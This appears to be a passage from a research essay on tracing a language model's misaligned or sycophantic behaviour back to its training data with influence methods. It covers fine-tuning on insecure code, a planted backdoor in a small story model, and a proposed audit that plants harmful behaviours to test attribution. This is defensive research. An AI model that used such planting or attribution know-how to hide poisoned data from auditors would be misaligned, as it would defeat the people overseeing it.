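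Another of their experiments suggests that planted labels are an incomplete test of attribution. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC with an off-the-shelf safety classifier. The classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC, but they report that filtering by EK-FAC was more effective. Some bad advice contributes much less to misalignment than the rest, so a ranking that misses it has lower recall but may be just as useful. An AUROC of 0.917 would still be poor for a rare source. With fifty planted documents in a million and the same normal distributions as before, only about three would reach the top 200.

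Kowal and colleagues traced "evil" and sycophantic behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned with LoRA on four datasets. Half of each dataset was normal, and the other half contained insecure code, dangerous medical advice, extreme opinions or wrong arithmetic. They tested ordinary influence functions and a method they call Concept Influence, which replaces the query's loss with the activation of an internal direction that represents the trait. This keeps the ranking of training examples from depending too heavily on the wording of one answer.

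Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced Qwen's evil trait more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model much more evil than training on all of them. With the insecure-code data, the model's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and around ten times higher after training on the selected subset. These rankings used only the self-attention layers, so that restriction left at least enough information to select examples that change the model's behaviour.

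Kowal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and reported a recall at 10 of 0.963. Half of the examples were planted, so this figure is presumably the share of the top ten that were planted. Random choice would score about 0.5. This task is much easier than finding fifty documents in a million.

Sampling a few late layers may work less reliably. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, took two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and used their harmful answers as queries. They calculated gradient similarity in only the last four transformer blocks and tested whether it ranked the insecure examples above matching secure ones. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. They chose four blocks based on a separate mathematics test, where using two was noticeably worse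 and using six or eight was little better. They didn't repeat the code test with all the layers, so the weak result for Qwen may have nothing to do with using only four blocks. The secure examples were also not in these models' training data, so the test compared seen data with unseen data rather than ranking examples within one training set.

### Behaviours from pretraining

The argument for sampling only the adapter fails if the behaviour came from pretraining. An auditor can still calculate how a pretraining document's loss covaries with the query's loss as the adapter's weights vary. But the result estimates how adding that document to the fine-tuning data would affect the query's loss. It can't estimate the document's effect during pretraining, because the weights that changed then are now fixed.

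Some behaviours may come from both fine-tuning and pretraining. Paulo and colleagues discuss one explanation of emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned. Attribution with an adapter posterior might correctly identify the bad advice that strengthened the persona but miss the pretraining documents the model learned it from. An auditor who saw a convincing list of fine-tuning examples could easily stop looking for other sources.

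For pretraining data, the subspace should include weights throughout the network and should not favour sharp directions. The sampler should draw its minibatches from pretraining text. A direction that is flat for a few thousand fine-tuning examples may be sharp for the pretraining data, so a posterior fitted to the fine-tuning set could give it far too much variance.

### A check an auditor could run

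An auditor who can fine-tune a copy of the model can test a subspace before relying on it. The auditor first plants several unrelated behaviours, using perhaps fifty documents for each and the same kind of training that probably produced the real behaviour. Some of the planted documents should look quite different from the query, since a method that matches wording would find the ones that resemble it. The auditor should also add similar documents that do not teach the behaviours, and train a second copy without the planted documents to confirm that those documents caused the behaviours.

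Next, the auditor samples in several subspaces, such as the whole adapter, the attention weights and a random subspace, with at least two seeds for each. The auditor should match the penalties and the numbers of independent draws, as in the retraining comparison proposed earlier, and use the same draws for every document within a run. Luo and colleagues used the same draws to compare two versions of each training response, so that differences between draws could not favour either version.

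On one H100 processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 26 seconds per input for 1,000 draws from Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, scoring a million documents would take roughly 300 days, while scoring a random sample of 5,000 ordinary documents plus fifty planted ones would take about a day and a half. Testing four subspaces with two seeds each on that sample would take 12 days on one processor, or less than two days on eight. Each ordinary document in the sample stands for 200 in the full set, so a planted document would probably make the top 200 of the full set only if it outranked all but about one of the sampled ordinary documents.

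The auditor can then compare the lists to separate noise from the effect of the restriction. Suppose two seeds in the same subspace share 60 of their top 100 documents, and two different subspaces share 55. Most of the disagreement is probably noise, and the auditor needs longer chains before choosing between the subspaces. If the seeds share 90 and the subspaces share only 30, the choice of subspace is changing the ranking, and the auditor can use recall on the planted documents to choose between them.

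Small differences in recall mean little. With fifty planted documents and a recall of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points even if each document is found or missed independently. Documents that teach the same behaviour will tend to be found or missed together, so the true uncertainty is larger. It is therefore better to plant five behaviours with ten documents each than one with fifty. If recall is low in every subspace, the auditor should try correlations instead of covariances, or a different query, before concluding that the restriction to a subspace is the cause.
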